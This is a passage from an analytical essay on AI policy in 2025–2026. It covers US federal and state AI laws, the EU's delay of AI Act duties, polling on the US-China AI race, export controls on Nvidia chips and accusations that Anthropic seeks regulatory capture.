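Three weeks after that vote, the administration published its AI Action Plan. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarises the plan's aim as supremacy in the race with China.

The White House plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), revived Cruz's idea of using federal money as leverage over states. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award AI funding, and to limit the funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, to remove legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". But it promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

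This was less than OpenAI had asked for in March, when it sought full protection from state laws. The plan and OpenAI's request both favour less regulation, but the plan also cites a January 2025 order in which Trump told agencies to cut regulation of every kind. The administration was already deregulating banks and power stations, so it did not need competition with China as a reason to deregulate AI. The race may have mattered more for other parts of the plan. Officials used it to support research into how AI models work and how to control them, arguing that the armed forces cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

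In the autumn, Republican leaders again tried and failed to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court, and make some federal funds conditional on states' compliance. The order's opening section describes a race with adversaries for supremacy. It also includes an older complaint from the 2024 campaign, that some states would force developers to build ideological bias into their models.

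The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchases of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium. However, a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Trump had used the race argument to justify acting alone, but he still lacked the votes in Congress for a national law, which the White House was continuing to request in March 2026.

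### States that regulated anyway

In August 2025 California was considering another safety bill from Wiener, SB 53. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom that month about the state's approach to frontier models, without naming the bill. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules that burdened their competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry.

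The Space Race is a poor example for Lehane's case. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for about 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and the United States still reached the Moon first. Lehane's request was also more modest than the comparison suggests. He wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would reduce duplication, but a company that believed safety rules would make the United States lose to China would be unlikely to recommend Europe's rules.

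Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The same governor heard much the same race argument about two bills by the same senator, which is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in American AI policy. But the bills were very different. SB 53 does not ban the release of risky models, and Anthropic publicly supported it. The cost and industry opposition changed between 2024 and 2025, while the race with China had, if anything, become a more common subject. This suggests that concern about China did not decide either case.

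New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, just over a week after Trump's order threatened states with lawsuits. The act also requires frontier developers to have safety plans and report incidents. Illinois has pursued its own frontier safety rules in SB 315. The order did not stop states from regulating, but the case for uniform rules may have influenced what they wrote. Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's law closer to California's, and Wiener's second bill was far weaker than his first. If the race argument has affected state law, it has probably helped make the rules lighter and more alike. Companies' complaints about cost and duplication would have encouraged the same changes.

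### Federal controls in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration itself began to supervise the release of AI models. Under an executive order on voluntary review issued that month, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the system in early November, so outsiders cannot easily check how it works.

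For almost three weeks, a government that had promised to free AI companies from red tape kept two of the best American models off the market. This does not fit a simple version of the race argument. The choice of export controls suggests that officials worried about foreigners getting the models, which is also a concern about rivals. Fear of China can lead a government to restrict its own companies as well as deregulate them. Politics may also have played a part, since David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, but the request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern.

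Trump's own statements shifted that autumn. On 14 September, in response to people who wanted AI development to slow down, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On that view, there was no need to argue about whether China would exploit a pause. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. He no longer denied that rules might be useful, and he now gave competition with China as his reason for limiting them.

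That position also shifted. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The reason for the change of tone is unclear. Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping in September to hold talks on AI's risks, and some of his officials had spent the summer deciding which models were safe to release. By early December he had not backed any binding federal safety rule.

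*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on 4 December, compared three major AI proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill, not law |
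| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for some harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, although overriding them was the main thing the White House and several large companies had wanted from Congress since 2025. The SAFE AI Act would directly challenge the race argument by letting the government limit the pace of development. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and a Republican Congress is unlikely to pass it without Trump's support.

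### Europe's delay

The European Union has also delayed some of its AI rules in the name of competitiveness. Its AI Act would have imposed duties from August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review.

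European officials had been under pressure since 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in advanced technology. Their argument was about growth and productivity and did not depend on anyone reaching AGI, and the United States was as much the competitor as China. The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

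The delay mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for particular purposes. If officials had feared losing a race to AGI, they would have had more reason to relax the duties that the Act had applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models. The same amendment also tightened the law by banning "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people.

### What Americans think about the race

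Americans want their country to lead in AI, but how strongly they want it depends on how pollsters ask. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a "must-win domain". Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found more moderate views among 3,488 adults. Neither organization asked whether people would give anything up for the lead, but the polling firm Change Research did. Swartz describes the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

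| Poll | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | How important it is, from 0 to 10, for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use | 72% answered 6 or more; 37% answered 10 |
| RAND, spring 2025 | How concerned they would be, from 0 to 10, if China became the leader | 72% answered 6 or more; 38% answered 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | Extremely or very, 43%; somewhat, 34%; not too or not at all, 22% |
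| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Which country is more advanced in developing AI | China, 36%; US, 12%; about equal, 18%; not sure, 33% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Whether they would choose stricter AI rules even if this might cede the lead to China | A majority chose stricter rules |

The Change Research poll covered 2,702 registered voters. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. A year earlier, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules at home and for slowing China's AI development. Many voters evidently see these as separate goals, and a politician can truthfully cite either majority.

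The trade-off may also matter less to voters than to officials. Three times as many Americans think China is ahead as think the United States is, although most measures of AI models put the United States ahead. Someone who believes that China is already winning loses nothing by agreeing to give up the lead. Respondents might answer differently if a poll described defeat the way supporters of the race argument do, as an authoritarian state gaining permanent military superiority.

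Years of race talk may have encouraged the belief that China is ahead, but an early version of that belief predates most of the talk. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey published in 2019, found that 52% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Its questions differ too much from Pew's to show how much the belief has grown.

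Republicans and Democrats now disagree about how important it is to lead in AI. In Pew's poll, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30 giving those answers. A single poll cannot show whether Republicans took this view from Trump, who often talks about dominance, or whether he is saying what they already thought.

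Some polls also come from people with an interest in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a March survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers, whose jobs AI threatens. Its finding agrees with Change Research's and with an earlier poll in TIME, in which a large majority doubted that the country should race China without domestic rules. Few AI polls have used wording agreed on by both sides. One exception came during the fight over SB 1047, after opponents published a poll whose wording supporters considered absurdly biased. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides then agreed on a neutral wording, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

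### Experiments on a China message

GovAI's 2019 survey included what seems to be the only experiment that varied a message about rivalry with China. Respondents were assigned at random to different groups, so the experiment can show whether the race argument changes minds. Some read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead, with a quotation from a senior security official. Others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article. Everyone then said whether they agreed with two statements, one for more investment in military AI and one for cooperation with China. Each statement mentioned a downside of the policy it supported.

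The message about staying ahead did little to change people's answers. Only the warning quoting Musk had a clear effect, which GovAI estimated as a 27% reduction in agreement with military investment. The similar warning quoting Hawking had no such effect, so the result may depend on the messenger or on chance. Most people did not see cooperation and military investment as alternatives. The correlation between their answers on the two policies was only –0.05, and 29% of those who supported cooperation also supported more military investment.

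This is weak evidence that the race argument fails to persuade. Before the experiment began, all the respondents, including the control group, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was under way. The experiment therefore measured the effect of an additional message, not the effect of the race idea on people who had not just read about it. The survey also predates ChatGPT and did not ask about safety rules. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a message about China changes support for regulating AI companies.

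A larger and more recent experiment did measure support for different kinds of regulation, but without such a message. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in the United States and China. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals that differed at random in three ways: whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. This preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

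Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This group still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. Officials and the people who lobby them mostly belong to it, which might help explain why the race argument has done better in Washington than in opinion polls.

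## Who gains from selling AI chips to China, and who from banning the sales?

Selling AI chips to China would enrich different companies than banning the sales would. On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about how his company's chips reach China. The chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also said that America must win the race (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). But Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and Huang had spent years trying to keep it open.

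### What the controls restrict

With more AI chips, a developer can train larger models, try more ideas and run its models for more customers. Better algorithms can make up for some of a shortage, but a developer with both good algorithms and plenty of chips can do more. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because Nvidia designs most of the best ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only a few companies make the necessary machines and high-bandwidth memory.

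American rules grade chips mainly by "total processing performance". This is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400.

An exporter needs a licence to sell chips above a certain performance score. Officials refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" gives the applicant a real chance. Switching from one policy to the other can matter as much as changing the score limit.

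The score leaves out some of what makes a chip useful. The H20 is slow at training, but it has fast memory, which often matters more when a model answers questions. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) calls it extremely valuable for that reason, though it is far from Nvidia's best chip.

### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
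| October 2023 | It blocks the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules, and Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which Trump's officials say in May they will not enforce |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, which stops sales |
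| July–August 2025 | Trump lets H20 sales resume in exchange for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% for the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | The department restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China |

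The H20 ban led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to drop the ban, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Phenomenal World points out that a few months earlier, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware.

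Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then said on television that the United States would sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The wording was tactless given China's history with the opium trade, and Chinese officials soon told developers not to buy the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter ending in October 2025.

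The H200 was a much larger concession, since it scores more than six times as high. On the day Trump announced it, his Justice Department revealed charges over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump giving economic reasons for the sales, which he said would support jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers.

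The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government takes its share through a 25% import tariff. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States, pays the tariff, has an independent laboratory test them and sends them on to China. Covington (2026), a law firm, notes that the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips if a company exports them from anywhere else. Sellers therefore cannot legally avoid the tariff by shipping directly to China.

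Members of Congress from both parties wanted tighter rules. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* reported in September 2025 that David Sacks was trying to get Senate Republicans to drop or weaken the act, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei supported it. The Senate passed the act as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December.

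The Chip Security Act, another 2025 bill, would require exporters to build in a way to check a chip's location. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. The same month, the full House voted 369–22 for a bill to control remote access to chips through the cloud.

Meanwhile the administration was approving sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The scale became public in November, when the Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing data. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that officials approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between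 December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD could buy 272,000 of them, although the Pentagon lists all four as linked to China's military. Few of the approved chips arrived, mostly because Beijing was slow to let them in.

### What a company may sell now

The position in early December 2026 is roughly this:

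- **Up to the level of the H200.** A company can apply for a licence to export these chips from the United States to China. The limit is a score of 21,000, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers.
- **Faster chips.** Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centres remain off limits in practice.
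- **Slower chips.** Nvidia can sell China products that stay under the limits, such as its RTX Pro 5500 graphics card.
- **Data centres abroad.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s.
- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require licences, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

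The last two come from a rule that took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after officials stopped enforcing it.

Nvidia decided to stop shipping the H200 although no new law required it to. Colette Kress, who ran the company for less than two weeks after Huang resigned, announced the decision on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia could presumably resume sales under its existing licences.

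### Huang's changing account of smuggling

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That month Nvidia also ridiculed Anthropic for repeating stories of smugglers who hid chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nineteen months later Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China.

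Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Both claims could be true, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and distributors, and a later buyer can illegally export chips that were first sold legally in Singapore. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

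Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and that American officials are investigating over smuggling. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which he disputes. The relationship was one reason he resigned in November. The board later reinstated him.

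Huang's denial in 2025 was convenient for Nvidia, because admitting to a smuggling problem would have strengthened the case for tracking its chips. The denial may also have been an honest mistake at first. But prosecutors had publicly described a large smuggling operation by the end of 2025, and Huang took another year to say he believed smuggling was happening.

Huang's claims about the race have also varied. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", citing its cheap energy and lighter regulation, which made American rules sound dangerous. After the remark attracted attention, he said that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win, which made Chinese developers sound too important to lose as customers. He has been more consistent about what America should do. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales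 to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

### Would sales keep China on American technology?

Supporters of chip sales share Sacks's idea of winning. His colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote, "Winning the AI race = market share." Developers who learn to use Nvidia's chips also learn its software, and moving to a competitor's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of code. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers, less revenue to spend on better chips and less chance of selling them abroad. Kessler gave a mild version of this argument in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He said that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

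Chinese buyers do pay for the software advantage, but the argument depends on Chinese companies being free to choose Nvidia, and Beijing has not let them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while the authorities withheld permission for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

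Beijing's reported plan was worse for the American strategy than a simple ban. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, with total approvals perhaps below 200,000, but wanted them to run the models on Chinese chips where possible. China would then get American chips for training, the task its own chips do worst, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

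Huawei's production problems also weaken the claim that American chip sales deprive it of customers. If a company can sell every chip it makes, a competitor's sales don't reduce its own. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. After that, the main obstacle was high-bandwidth memory. Transformer cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce enough of it in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Washington approved the sale of almost three times that many American chips in six months, and the H200 is faster than the 910C.

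The forecast is more than a year old, and Huawei also had a stockpile of foreign memory, so its actual output may have been higher. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote in August that Chinese-made chips had already cornered the Chinese market. But a large market share is easier to win when most competitors are shut out. Chinese chip makers' 41% share in 2025 shows how many chips they sold compared with foreign companies, but it is weak evidence of whether their customers had enough.

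The argument for sales is stronger over ten years. A protected market gives Huawei reliable customers, money to improve its chips and engineers who write software for them. Americans may one day regret having helped create that market, but supporters of sales would need to show that selling more chips now would have prevented it. China has funded its chip industry heavily since 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national goal long before the American export controls of October 2022. Its government would also have been reckless to rely on American supplies after a previous president had cut them off.

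The argument for spreading American technology is also stronger outside China. A data centre in Brazil or Malaysia might well buy from Huawei if Nvidia could not supply it, and preventing that does not require selling chips to China. The November rule slows sales to countries like these, which is a drawback. But buying Nvidia chips would not make a country rely entirely on American technology, because Chinese open-weight models run well on them too.

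### Is computing power China's main constraint?

Supporters of controls think China has enough talent, data and electricity but not enough chips. DeepSeek's chief executive said much the same in 2024. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, defended the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

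Prices suggest that the shortage is real. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which they probably wouldn't have done if they could get enough better chips. But Beijing's own limits on imports and the growth of AI worldwide also raise prices, so the increase can't be attributed to American controls alone.

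The buyers' behaviour also helps to settle an earlier dispute about how much China wants American chips. In September 2025, when Chinese officials and companies were boasting about domestic chips, Sacks concluded that "China is not desperate for our chips." Transformer replied that the boasts were propaganda, perhaps intended to make the US offer something better than the H20. The US did offer better chips, and the Chinese government still turned most of them away. It evidently meant what it said about depending less on America, but Chinese AI companies, which would have to train their models on the alternatives, were much keener to buy.

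Critics of the controls argue that after four years, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Phenomenal World presents DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as a dilemma for supporters of the controls. Either the ban worked and DeepSeek succeeded without American chips, or DeepSeek obtained smuggled chips and the ban failed.

DeepSeek's own account supports a third possibility, that R1 mainly shows the first version of the controls was badly designed. The company wrote in *Nature* that it had trained R1 on 512 of Nvidia's H800s, American chips that China could buy legally until October 2023. R1 is little evidence of how a Chinese laboratory would do without American chips, because none of the leading ones has had to manage without them. They have had old stock, weaker legal chips, smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries.

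Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the middle figure would be a serious leak, but it is about a sixth of what the Commerce Department approved in half a year. While the licences were open, legal sales could have supplied China with far more chips than smuggling did.

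| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales keep China on American technology | Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips and software | Beijing limits imports and steers companies towards Chinese chips |
| Sales starve Huawei | A protected market helps Huawei grow | Huawei has had trouble making enough chips for the customers it has |
| Computing power is China's main constraint | High prices, large orders for weaker chips, complaints from Chinese developers | Chinese models are only months behind |
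| Controls do not work | Smuggling and remote access | Most of the world's AI computing power is still in the United States |

The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without stopping Chinese companies from building good models. The gap of a few months between the best American and Chinese models may understate the controls' effect, because a country short of chips can train an excellent model and still struggle to run it for many customers.

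The next year should provide better evidence. The gap between American and Chinese models should widen during 2027 if the remote-access rule works and chips remain scarce. If the gap stays the same, supporters of the controls will have a harder time explaining why.

### Who makes money?

| Group | If sales go ahead | If the government bans them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More revenue, and Chinese developers who keep using its software | Lost sales, though it can sell some of the same capacity elsewhere |
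| American cloud companies | More competition for scarce chips | Easier access to chips, but fewer Chinese customers abroad |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Better-equipped Chinese competitors | Weaker competitors, and possibly cheaper computing |
| Chinese chip makers | A strong competitor at home | A protected market |
| Chinese AI companies | Better chips | Higher costs and slower research |
| US Treasury | A 25% tariff | No tariff |

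**Nvidia** has the most obvious interest in selling. It earned about $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue, and Huang has valued the market at about $50 billion a year. Recent sales have been much lower, with licensed sales to China of the H200's family of chips coming to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia can easily do without these sales, since its total revenue was already $57 billion a quarter a year earlier. The orders for RTX Pro 5500 cards have a combined list price of more than $35 billion, but some may not become sales.

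Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia reportedly planned to charge roughly $27,000 per H200, so $2.4 billion would pay for about 90,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 that Reuters' sources said were in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have shipped many of those chips without recording a sale, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

**Cloud companies** are divided. Microsoft endorsed the GAIN AI Act, and Amazon reportedly told Senate staff that it also supported the bill. Both buy enormous numbers of chips, and the bill would have given them priority. Nvidia replied that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because sales to China took nothing away from American customers. If so, the bill would have cost Nvidia very little. Oracle has less reason to favor strict controls, because it has rented computing power in Malaysia to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The November rule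 puts that kind of business at risk.

**Chinese chip makers** also gain from a ban, though its American supporters don't like to mention this. With American chips hard to get in China, Cambricon, a Huawei competitor, had about 44 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. A Huawei executive who wants Nvidia's customers would welcome the same ban as a Republican senator who wants to stop Nvidia's sales. Chinese AI companies would lose from a ban, but the stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing has so far given more weight to the chip makers' interests.

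**The Treasury** gains from every sale the government approves, which is awkward because the government is supposed to judge each sale by its risk to national security. The amounts are small. If the tariff applied to the full price, $2.4 billion in sales would have brought in $600 million, less than the government spends in an hour. The revenue also did not stop the Treasury from supporting tighter rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. But that rule cost the Treasury almost nothing, because chips shipped straight from Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre were never subject to the tariff.

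A department rarely announces that another department wrote its rule. The Commerce Department may have lost the White House's confidence after approving so many sales. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Commerce Secretary Lutnick faces a subpoena if he does not testify to the Senate committee on 17 December.

### Did Nvidia capture chip policy?

The H200 decision meets part of the test for corrosive capture. Huang lobbied for months to weaken a rule that cost his company money, and the government then weakened it. He is also unusually close to the administration. Trump called him twice while Huang was out of his job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

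It is less certain that the lobbying caused the change. Trump allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations with China, which had threatened to cut off the rare earths that American factories need. If he wanted a truce, he might have offered the chips even without Huang's lobbying. Trump also likes deals in which the government takes a share. Within a year, the administration also tightened the rules on remote access, a change Nvidia could be expected to oppose. By then, Huang's personal troubles had made him a less useful ally.

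The test also requires harm to the public interest. Someone who thinks market share decides the race can see the H200 decision as good policy that happened to enrich Nvidia. Beijing's limits on imports of the chips weaken that view.

### Do the controls protect Anthropic and OpenAI?

Nvidia has made its own accusation of capture. After Anthropic called for stricter controls in the spring of 2025, Nvidia replied that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." On this view, companies that sell expensive closed models want the government to hold back the Chinese companies that give theirs away.

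American AI developers have a financial interest in chip controls because they lose money when customers switch to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its main models, may have more to lose than most. Controls can delay the next Chinese model and raise the price of using it through a Chinese company, but they cannot remove existing models such as Kimi, which an American company can download and run on its own servers. OpenAI would benefit in the same way from the further controls it requested in March 2025.

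Anthropic's defenders reply that its position has cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by businesses in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operate. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and Amodei later put it at several hundred million. The loss was several per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion a year.

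Turning away customers is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than a speech, but those customers included competitors, and some Chinese laboratories have trained their own models on Claude's answers. Refusing to serve them therefore protects Anthropic's product as well as American security. A company's willingness to give up its own revenue also doesn't justify taking away another company's, and Nvidia bears most of the cost of a chip ban.

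Amodei has also kept criticising Nvidia, on which Anthropic partly depends. In November 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, at Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A company that cared only about money would probably have stayed quiet, although Anthropic risks less than most developers by offending Nvidia because it also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

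Amodei's position is at least consistent with his view of AI. If powerful models arrive within a few years and give whoever has them a large military advantage, a temporary shortage of chips in China matters a great deal, even if it helps Huawei in the long run. Krishnan, who does not think AGI is close, expects a long competition for customers, in which a shortage mostly gives China a reason to build its own chips. The two could therefore disagree about whether to sell even if they agreed about Huawei's output.

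## Do AI safety rules protect the leading companies from competition?

Some safety rules help the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can pay for lawyers, testers and security more easily than a small one. It also knows more about its technology than most officials do, so it often helps write the tests that it and its competitors must pass. If a rule stops developers from releasing open-weight models, customers lose a cheap alternative to closed ones. People who criticize safety rules on these grounds usually single out Anthropic, which campaigns for AI regulation and sells closed models.

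### The accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia had made a similar charge that June, telling reporters in Paris that Dario Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

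Amodei answered Sacks a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups use Anthropic's models, so it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups.

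The exemption is good evidence against the simplest form of the accusation. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could profit from having many start-ups that pay to use Claude and few that compete with it by training their own models.

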